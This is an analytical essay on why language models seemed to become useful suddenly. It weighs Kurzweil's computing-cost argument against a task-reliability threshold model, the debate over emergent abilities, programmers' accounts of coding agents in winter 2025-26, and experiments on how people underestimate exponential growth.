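1. The computation that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1939.
2. A language model works well only above a certain size, so it needs a certain amount of computation.
3. People knew how to build such models before they could afford to.
4. The price of the necessary computation became low enough in about 2022.
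5. Language models therefore became feasible at about that time.

Kurzweil said in his South by Southwest talk that "we knew how to do large language models years ago". This is true only if "years" means a few years, since the transformer dates from 2017.

If 100 billion parameters are enough, as Kurzweil claims, language models should have begun to work in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In some ways they did, but the later ChatGPT was easier to use, largely because it was trained further on conversations. Cheaper chips don't account for that change of method.

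### How much cheaper computing explains

In TWiT's interview, Kurzweil's chart shows that a computer from 1939 performed 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, while a recent Nvidia chip performs about half a trillion. That is about a 71-quadrillion-fold increase (he says 75 quadrillion), or 56 doublings. Over the 85 years to 2024, computing power per dollar therefore doubled about every year and a half.

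At this rate, a dollar buys 2^(2/1.52) ≈ 2.5 times as much computation after two years. Kurzweil's faster recent estimate, a doubling every sixteen months, gives 2.8 times. Such a chart is also too rough to date events to the nearest year or two. Within a few months, Kurzweil put the best machine at 65 billion calculations per second per dollar at South by Southwest, 130 billion at the Bessemer event and half a trillion at TED. The highest figure is nearly eight times the lowest, a difference of more than four years of average growth.

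Developers increased the computation in their largest training runs much faster than chips got cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. It also estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third as much computation. This second estimate is very uncertain. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in what researchers call effective compute.

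| Source of growth | Per year | Over two years | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| Higher spending on computation | 3.2 times | 10 times | 3.3 |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | 9 times | 3.2 |
| All three | 15 times | 225 times | 7.8 |

(The spending row is what remains of the fivefold growth after the fall in price.)

Cheaper computation accounts for 1.3 of the 7.8 doublings, or about a sixth. The uncertainty about algorithms barely changes that share, which would be a fifth if their efficiency only doubled each year and a seventh if it grew fivefold. If only price-performance had improved, the 225-fold growth would have taken about twelve years, and a model that arrived in 2022 would have arrived in 2032.

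Kurzweil's explanation is much stronger over longer periods. Suppose the computation to train a model cost $5 million in 2020. At his average rate, the same computation would have cost about $190 million in 2012, $5 billion in 2005 and more than $4 trillion in 1990. No one could have paid the 1990 price, but a large company could have paid the 2012 price if anyone had known what to build and believed it would work. This leaves aside the difficulty of making so many slower chips work together.

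Besides hardware, Kurzweil points to greater investment and better software. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he showed a second chart, showing that the computation used to train leading models doubles every six months. He said this growth has meant "a greater investment" because it outpaces the fall in the cost of computation. On TWiT, when the host asked whether computation was the only reason for AI's progress, he called it "a necessary capability" and also credited software, where he said gains can reach a factor of millions for some problems. He had written in 2001 that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI.

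Kurzweil's 2001 theory, with its loop of rising investment, fits the years around 2022 better than his recent short version does. But it doesn't explain why investment jumped then, and companies can't triple their spending every year for long.

The linear view also cannot explain why so many people missed the change. Someone in 2020 who expected price-performance to rise by the same amount in the next two years as in the last two would have predicted 1.6 times the 2020 level, when the trend gives 2.5 times. That error is too small to make ChatGPT a surprise. The error becomes large only over longer periods. Over ten years, the same method would have predicted a doubling, when the trend gives almost a hundredfold rise. People who were surprised in late 2022 had more likely missed the spending and the new training methods, or had never tried a language model.

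### Did he choose the trends to fit?

Critics often accuse Kurzweil of picking examples that suit him. The forum post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* includes the complaint that he "cherry-picked his examples" and leaves out technologies that didn't follow his law, as well as the reply that this criticism is "much less useful if it isn't specific".

Kurzweil answers critics differently depending on the chart. For his chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. This answers the charge that he invented the pattern, but all fifteen lists could share a bias, because people tend to know recent history in more detail than ancient history. The computing chart is stronger evidence because he says he noticed the trend more than forty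 years ago, so about half of the chart records what happened afterwards.

Others, such as Modis, object that exponential growth always flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to individual technologies, but argues that when one nears its limits, another takes over. In computing this has happened four times, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional computing to take over, perhaps using carbon nanotubes. The newest machines on his chart still use integrated circuits, made by Google and Nvidia, so the trend has continued, but not in the way he forecast. This is evidence against predictions that computing would have stalled by now. However, the four earlier transitions don't guarantee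 that another technology will take over when integrated circuits reach their limits.

Econlib (2005), an economics website, asked how anyone could know that growth was about to take off until it nearly had. In computing, people can use a logarithmic chart to see whether growth is on trend long before the numbers become large, but in 2005 nobody had such a chart for AI capability.

### From computation to capability

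The hardest step in Kurzweil's theory is getting from the price of computation to what a computer can do with it. At TED, he said he arrived at 2029 for human-level AI by assuming that computing would stay on trend and that human-level AI would take about a trillion calculations per second. In his 2001 essay, he estimated that the human brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

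If both figures describe a whole machine, they differ by 14 doublings, or more than twenty years of his trend. They agree only if he meant a trillion per dollar and a machine costing $20,000. Kurzweil argued in his defence in 2001 that even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. But at one doubling every year and a half, a thousandfold error moves it by fifteen years, half the time between 1999 and 2029.

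On the per-dollar reading, Kurzweil's Nvidia chip was one doubling short of a trillion in 2024 and would have reached it by about the end of 2025. He did not move his forecast earlier. At the Bessemer Venture Partners event, he said that "we have the calculations" and that accurate data was now in short supply. He may well be right, but his price-performance chart doesn't measure data.

In 2001 he also thought the most promising route to the software was to copy the brain's design, which tiny robots would scan from inside by 2030. Language models learned from text instead, and in 2024 he told the South by Southwest audience that the brain's specialised layout was something "we actually don't need". But in his 2001 essay he had also predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's books and magazines, which is close to how developers now train language models.

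### How his predictions have fared

On TWiT, Kurzweil gave himself a score of 86% on the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009, counting as correct any that came true within a year of that date. The score depends on the scorer's judgment, such as whether a device that exists but that few people use counts as a hit. All 147 predictions concern a year before language models mattered, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about 2029.

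His writings contain other dated predictions that are easier to judge. These five are only a selection, so they don't show how accurate his predictions are overall.

| Prediction | Made in | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers read documents and model what they have read, by the 2010s | 2001 | Roughly right, perhaps slightly late |
| $1,000 buys as much computation as a human brain, about 2023 | 2001 | Wrong by a factor of 20 to 40 on his own figures |
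| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight, in five to ten years | 2003 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology that makes almost any product from cheap materials, in the 2020s | 2005 | No sign yet |
| Human-level AI by 2029 | 1999 | Open |

The computing prediction is the most revealing because it follows directly from the law. At half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys 500 trillion calculations per second, but he had forecast 20,000 trillion. Inflation since 2001 explains some of the gap, but the rest puts computing six to eight years behind his forecast. He had expected yearly doublings that would become more frequent.

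The 2029 forecast has two parts. The first is that a computer will pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. He wants the test to last hours, with a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. The second is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do, all at once.

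Kurzweil expects about five years in which some people say that computers have passed the test and others refuse to believe it, with everyone convinced by 2029. Until then, the forecast is hard to refute, and claims of success don't confirm it. OpenAI's announcement of an "AGI era" in September 2026 is the sort of disputed claim he predicted.

Kurzweil's forecast already looks good compared with those of experts at the time. He says that Stanford held a conference in response to it and that several hundred specialists took part. Most of them agreed that human-level AI would come, but they typically estimated that it would take a hundred years. If it arrives before about 2064, Kurzweil's forecast will have been closer than theirs.

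## How gradual improvement becomes sudden usefulness

Cheaper computing alone can't explain why so many people went from ignoring language models to using them every week. Usefulness doesn't have to rise in step with computing power, or even with test scores. Someone with a task either gives it to the model or does it herself, and a small improvement in the model can change which she chooses.

### A task with twenty steps

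Suppose a task has 20 steps and takes an office worker 60 minutes by hand. If she gives it to a model, she spends 15 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result. If the result is wrong, she throws it away and does the task by hand, for a total of 75 minutes.

When the model succeeds with probability *P*, her expected time in minutes is

15 + 60 × (1 − *P*)

This is less than 60 only if *P* is above 25%, which is the usefulness threshold for this task. Below it, she saves time by ignoring the model.

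Suppose the model gets each of 20 steps right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result. Then the probability that the whole result is right is *P* = *p*^20, and *p* has to be above about 93% before the model is worth using.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Expected time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 74 min |
| 90% | 12% | 68 min |
| 93.3% | 25% | 60 min |
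| 95% | 36% | 53 min |
| 97% | 54% | 42 min |
| 99% | 82% | 26 min |

When the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, its error rate halves, but she gains nothing because she is still better off working by hand. A smaller rise, from 93.3% to 99%, cuts the time she spends by more than half.

The time she saves doesn't jump at the threshold; at 94% it is about two minutes, which she would hardly notice. The improvement feels sudden partly because people stop testing a tool that hasn't worked for them. She might try the model at 90%, when it fails seven times out of eight, and not try it again until it has reached 99%, when it works four times out of five.

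A model can suddenly become useful without exponential growth in capability. If its reliability per step starts at 85% and rises by one percentage point a year, it can be useless to someone for eight years and worth using in the ninth. A sudden change in usefulness is therefore poor evidence that capability has jumped, or that it is growing exponentially.

The same arithmetic explains how progress can look slow and fast at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the longest task that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the model's reliability per step. A model needs 91.7% reliability per step to manage 8 steps, 95.8% for 16, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in reliability than the last. People who test models on short questions will therefore see progress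 slow, even as those who give them long tasks see the length that models can handle keep doubling.

Reliability also limits how long a task worth handing over can be. If instructions and checking always take a quarter of the manual time, the limit is 13 steps at 90% reliability, 27 steps at 95% and 138 steps at 99%. A programmer whose tasks mostly have 15 to 25 steps would hand over almost none of them at 90% and almost all of them at 95%.

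### Where the example is too simple

The formula *p*^20 assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a simple, repetitive task. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model add that word's number to a running total. The models had all the facts and the whole plan, so they only had to carry out each step correctly.

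Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best one in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the model's earlier answers. Such models were therefore even less able to complete long tasks than the table suggests. Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes. In a separate test of how many steps a model could do in one turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

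In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent working on METR's software tasks has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. If so, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had estimated that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he says he thinks the chance of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task.

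That conclusion may be premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In METR's data, these attempts don't clearly support a falling failure rate, though Zhao's method relies on assumptions the data can't verify.

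For someone using a model, it matters more that failures cluster in particular tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded at every attempt at a METR task or failed at every attempt. If attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So the office worker may do better than the model's average success rate implies. If the model always succeeds at 12% of her tasks and never at the others, and she learns which ones, she saves 45 minutes on each of those tasks even though the model is below the threshold overall. Users who have learned what a model is good for can find it useful well before newcomers do.

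The other large assumption is that checking is quick. The threshold is the time spent on instructions and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. If instructions and checking took 45 minutes instead of 15, the model would have to succeed 75% of the time, which requires 98.6% reliability per step. The threshold also rises if checking misses some failures. If a fifth of them get past her and each takes five hours to fix later, it rises from 25% to 58%.

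Programmers can easily check code by running automated tests, but the tests miss a lot. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the ag solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat this result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

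Thresholds also depend on how a job fits together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a worker who keeps retrying until the AI succeeds. In the twenty-step example the threshold would still be 25%, because each attempt costs 15 minutes and has to save more than that on average. But the consequences on either side of it are more extreme. At 90% reliability per step, retrying takes about two hours on average, and at 99% it takes 18 minutes. (If failures cluster, retrying a task that the model can't do takes forever.)

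In their model, a worker can also hand over several neighbouring steps at once and check only the last. Suppose two steps each take 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds at each 70% of the time. Handing over one step alone takes an expected 8.6 minutes (6 / 0.7), which is slower than doing it by hand. Handing over both together still takes only 6 minutes per attempt. The AI gets both right 49% of the time, so the expected time is 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. If a step that the AI does badly comes between them, the same AI saves no time.

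Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may change little until it becomes worthwhile to give AI longer chains of steps, at which point firms reorganise abruptly. They find that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, which supports the idea of chains, but they don't show that firms have switched suddenly.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains before ChatGPT came out. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tests, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their claim was about size, but larger models mostly came later, so a jump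 with size could also look like a jump in time.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. On the twenty-step task, if a test accepts only a completely correct answer, the score rises from 12% to 36% and then 82% as reliability per step rises from 90% to 95% and then 99%. If the test gives credit for each correct step, the score equals the reliability per step, so it rises only from 90% to 99%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored models with continuous measures, the curves became mostly smooth, according to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some of the jumps could be genuine.

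Later work suggests that some abilities do improve suddenly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues took snapshots of models during training and tested them on two multiple-choice exams. They counted right answers and also measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise smoothly. That probability still stayed low until the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell to a certain level, and then it rose sharply.

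*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counter-example, a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given level of difficulty unless it has enough layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. This proves that a real jump is possible, but not that the jumps Wei and colleagues reported were of this kind.

So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. It matters less to users than the word "mirage", used by critics of emergence, suggests. The office worker also needs the whole task done right, because she can't send a client a contract with 19 correct clauses and one seriously harmful one. A jump that disappears when a researcher awards partial credit may still accurately show when the model became useful to her. The critics add that researchers could have anticipated the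 jump by tracking reliability per step.

### Instructions, chat and tools

The threshold for usefulness can also fall, because a model doesn't need to be as reliable when it is quicker to instruct or its mistakes are easier to fix.

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to do what its user asks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists it among the proposed explanations for abilities that researchers had attributed to model size. OpenAI described its version, InstructGPT, in March 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked models' answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to produce answers like the ones the contractors preferred. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

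The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Careful prompting could therefore close part of the gap, but it took effort from the user. In the twenty-step task, suppose that finding the right prompt and checking the answer took 50 minutes. The model would have needed about 99% reliability per step to be worth using. If instruction tuning cuts the 50 minutes to 15, 93% is enough, so a model with 95% reliability becomes worth using without getting any better at the steps.

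A chat interface reduces the time lost to failures, because the user can point out a mistake instead of starting again. If a five-minute follow-up fixes one failure in five, the threshold for the twenty-step task drops from 25% success to 15%. The model behind ChatGPT was eight months old when the chatbot came out, so greater capability can't be the whole reason for the rush of users in November 2022. It is hard to say how much the chat format contributed, since ChatGPT was also free and attracted enormous publicity.

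Tools let a model catch its own mistakes. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it catches and fixes half of its errors this way, a model with 90% reliability per step performs like one with 95%, and its success rate on the twenty-step task triples to 36%. This depends on the model reacting sensibly to the error message. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, in the failed runs its researchers read, a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

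A model's context is the text it can consider at once, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 had room for about 2,000 tokens, too few for most software projects. Willison (2025) notes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that Claude Opus 4.5 had room for 200,000. Agents can work past this limit by compaction, which means summarising the work so far when the context is nearly full and continuing from the summary. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, trained to work this way over millions of tokens. Willison notes that Claude Code already did something similar.

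### The coding agents of winter 2025–26

Opus 4.5 had the same context and output limits as Anthropic's earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5, so longer context can't explain why programmers found it so much better. Many of them did. On 4 January 2026 Willison (2026) called the latest models an inflection point, at which models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". That is close to a description of the twenty-step task. (He and Fowler both put GPT-5.2 in November, though OpenAI released it on 11 December, so even careful observers were a little vague about the date.)

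Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the November and December releases "the tipping point", as LeadDev reported in January. Paul Ford, a former head of a software firm, wrote in February that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Later that month, Karpathy said that coding agents had begun to work in December, and he credited the models' quality and their persistence on long tasks. His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. He said that three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend.

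Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, said in a video that Willison quoted on 30 January that he had looked at these tools from time to time for two years and had thought they were garbage every time. Then he tried Claude Code and found it astonishing. In a few days he built a polished lighting application for an audience of three people, which he could never have justified writing by hand. Someone who checks only now and then will experience even steady progress as a jump. The threshold for usefulness is even lower for a project that nobody would otherwise do, because the tool doesn't have to be better than doing the work by hand.

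Willison collects such testimony under a tag called "november-2025-inflection", so it isn't a random sample, and people who noticed nothing that winter had less reason to write about it. Some accounts describe more gradual improvement. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes coding agents improving greatly in the summer of 2025 and again in December and January, and estimates that they went from helping with 20% of the writer's coding effort in August to about 60%.

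The ECI doesn't show a jump in capability, and METR's time horizons are too imprecise to settle whether there was one. Results on coding benchmarks are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, against 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 from September. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the same two models scored 58.1% and 42.8%. Someone following only SWE-bench Verified would have seen almost no progress that autumn, despite the 15-point difference on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench is closer to an agent's everyday work, but this result compares two companies' models on a single test.

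The share of agents' code that maintainers would accept is a better guide to usefulness. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed METR's results and found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one. Its author concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. That conclusion goes too far, because the data cover only a handful of models and, as a reader objected in the post's discussion, some were not their makers' best. The data also stop at Sonnet 4.5, just before the winter in question.

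Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked for users before it stopped or they interrupted it. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were gradually learning to trust the agent with more, and that existing models could already do more than people let them.

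Success is harder to observe than running time. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of times people had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic doesn't give the success rates, but suppose the rate on twenty-step tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Reliability per step would have risen only from about 92% to 96%, but that would have made the tasks worth handing over.

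Usage changed as one would expect if more tasks were crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. However, the mix of users was also changing, and Anthropic used its own models to classify the sessions.

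These figures fit Willison's account, in which steady improvement crossed a threshold, better than they fit a sudden leap in the models. They don't rule out a leap on long programming tasks, where the Terminal-Bench scores suggest there may have been one. But Karpathy's reversal could have happened without it. If most of a programmer's tasks are similarly difficult, a model becomes good enough to do them at about the same time, so a small improvement in the model can take him from writing 80% of his code by hand to delegating 80% of it.

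## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

A threshold can make steady progress feel sudden even to someone who judges growth perfectly, but most people underestimate exponential growth. When psychologists show people the start of an exponential series and ask for a later value, their guesses are usually far too low. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* uses the same definition. Kurzweil's "intuitive linear" view is much the same idea.

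Exponential growth bias is well established, but the evidence that it explains people's mistakes about AI is much weaker. A good deal of that evidence comes from one doctoral dissertation.

### Guessing the next number

In 1975 the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the index would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

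Three years later Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summed up such guesses in a rule. When a series grows by a factor of *e*^*b* each year, people extrapolate as if the factor were *α* × *e*^(*βb*), where *α* is about 1 and *β* is usually below 0.2. In the pollution series *b* is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. If *β* is 0.2, people use a factor of 1.22, which raises the index from 148 to only about 400 in five years.

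This is worse than a linear extrapolation, since adding the latest yearly gain, 93, five times would have given 613. So the rule describes people who are right to multiply but multiply by far too little.

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether seeing more data points would improve people's guesses. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden 16 problems each, with 20 seconds per problem. Some students saw a curve as three points, while others saw the same curve as five or seven. A rival theory held that people fit the simplest polynomial through the points they see, so more points should have raised the guesses. The table shows typical guesses for the curve that runs from 3 to 148, calculated from the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results. The correct answer for this curve was about 8,100.

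| Points shown | Guess that the polynomial theory predicts | Typical guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

People's guesses were worse when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring points, which get smaller as the points get closer together. Even the students who saw three points had no better sense of the growth rate and were just more willing to name a large number.

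Wagenaar and Timmers also replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond, and people who saw more stages of its growth again judged it less accurately. People who read about every new language model may likewise judge progress less accurately than those who look once a year, though none of these experiments asked people to judge anything like a language model.

Other ways of showing the data do help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did considerably better when the series fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave correct answers. A growing population, for example, can be shown as a shrinking area of land per person. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but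 underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. They did better with noiseless curves and with logarithmic scales. Measurements of language models are very noisy, so extending them by eye on a chart with a linear scale resembles the condition in which people underestimated growth.

### Savings and epidemics

The bias can cost people money. Someone who saves $1,000 a year at 7% interest has about $200,000 after 40 years, although she paid in only $40,000. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. Stango and Zinman found in 2009 that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences.

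People are also too confident in their guesses. In an experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants with money at stake strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were. A calculator can correct arithmetic errors, but not a misunderstanding of how the quantity grows.

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test how people judge exponential growth that they are following in the news. In March 2020, participants in the study *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so someone can underestimate how fast a thing is growing while overestimating how much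 of it there is.

Correcting people's underestimates of exponential growth made them more willing to support social distancing, but warning them about the mistake may not be enough to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants in one version of the question and 91% in another expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then made the same mistake themselves. They also greatly underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease. If cases double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, but only 32-fold if they double every six days. People did better when given doubling times instead of growth rates, and when asked how much time a measure would gain instead of how many cases it would prevent.

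In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people's estimates were also much more accurate on logarithmic charts, and about right when the growth rate was around 31%. Training has had more mixed results. In *Is my visualization better than yours*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the bias with graphs, and people with a better mathematical education learned more from them. But people with advanced training in mathematics also show the bias.

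Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed a seminal study that researchers increasingly cite and concluded that it was seriously flawed. He took this as a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponentials too. The criticism is a good reason to check old numbers before repeating them, but it doesn't undo the main finding that people underestimate exponential growth, which other researchers have since reproduced with savings, graphs and infections.

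In everyday life, a low guess may not be a mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue "uninhibited", but outside an experiment, many things that grow exponentially level off. People also have experience of progress that slows down. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) studied how people expect the learning of a skill to slow with practice. Someone who thinks of a language model as a kind of learner might expect its progress to slow too, and could be wrong about the model without having misunderstood exponential growth.

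### What people thought machines could do in 2017

In his dissertation at the University of Utah's business school, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) proposed that growth bias makes people underestimate both what AI can already do and how fast it will improve. He added a second bias, motivated reasoning, the habit of reaching the conclusions one would like to be true. He tested these ideas in six online studies with Americans, whom he paid 10 to 30 cents each.

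On 19 September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people in what year they expected computers or robots to be able to do each of twelve tasks, "or to have already completed" it. They could also answer "never". By his count, machines had already done four of the tasks, had arguably done another four and had not done the remaining four.

| Task | Done by machines? | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
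| Beat a human at matching images | Yes, 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | Yes, 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | Yes, 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | Yes, 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a human | Arguably | 2025 | 15% |
| Write computer programs like a human's | Arguably | 2030 | 15% |
| Write news articles like a human's | Arguably | 2030 | 29% |
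| Produce music like a human's | Arguably | 2030 | 30% |
| Host a game show | No | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | No | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | No | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | No | Never | 73% |

For each of the four tasks that had already been achieved, at least half of the participants said it would happen in the future or never. For example, a program called Libratus had beaten four professional poker players in a 20-day tournament earlier that year.

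The size of the error is less certain. No task had a median answer in the past, whether or not machines had already done it, and asking for a year may lead people to name a future one. One of the finished tasks, identifying cancer, is also debatable, because Meikle's main evidence is that IBM's Watson recommended the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, which isn't the same as identifying the cancer. Participants also had a reasonable sense of which tasks were harder, since they rarely answered "never" for the finished tasks and often did for founding a religion.

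Meikle attributes the low estimates to growth bias. But someone who answered 2020 for poker didn't have to extrapolate, and may just not have heard of Libratus.

### The bank deposit study

To measure the bias itself, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine putting $1 in a bank. He gave each person one of six yearly growth rates and the balance after each of the first three years. They then had to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper.

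| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct balance after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 sextillion | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 99% | $13 nonillion | 95% |

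For $1 growing at 10% a year over 20 years, the median error was $3.73. Someone who ignored compounding and added ten cents a year would answer $3 and be off by the same amount. At 50% growth, the median error was $3,285, equivalent to answering $40 when the correct answer was $3,325.

Meikle concludes that people become less accurate as growth gets faster and the period longer. But he measures errors in dollars, which makes this result almost inevitable, because someone who always guesses 90% too low will be off by more dollars when the right answer is larger. The share of people who guess too low is a better guide. That share rises with the growth rate until growth reaches 50%, then stays above 90%.

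Computing power per dollar has grown by very roughly 50% a year, so the growth rates in the study aren't absurd. But its periods of 20 and 40 years are long, and as with Kurzweil's chart of computing, linear thinking leads to much smaller errors over two or three years.

### Ordinary people and experts

If growth bias shaped what people expect of AI, their forecasts should be least accurate for the distant future. Nobody can check that directly, so Meikle compared the forecasts of 388 ordinary people with those of AI experts whom other researchers had surveyed between 2009 and 2013. He predicted that ordinary people would expect progress to take longer than the experts did.

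Ordinary people predicted earlier dates for AI milestones than experts did. For an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, their median was 2040, while the experts had given 2045. For a 90% chance, they gave 2055, twenty years earlier than the experts. For an even chance of AI passing a one-hour Turing test, the medians were 2030 for ordinary people and 2040 for experts.

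Meikle reports that this went against his hypothesis. He didn't have the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. He also notes that the experts might be wrong, and that they might have answered differently in 2017. Still, his bank study found that people underestimated most over long periods, whereas here ordinary people were furthest ahead of the experts on the most distant date.

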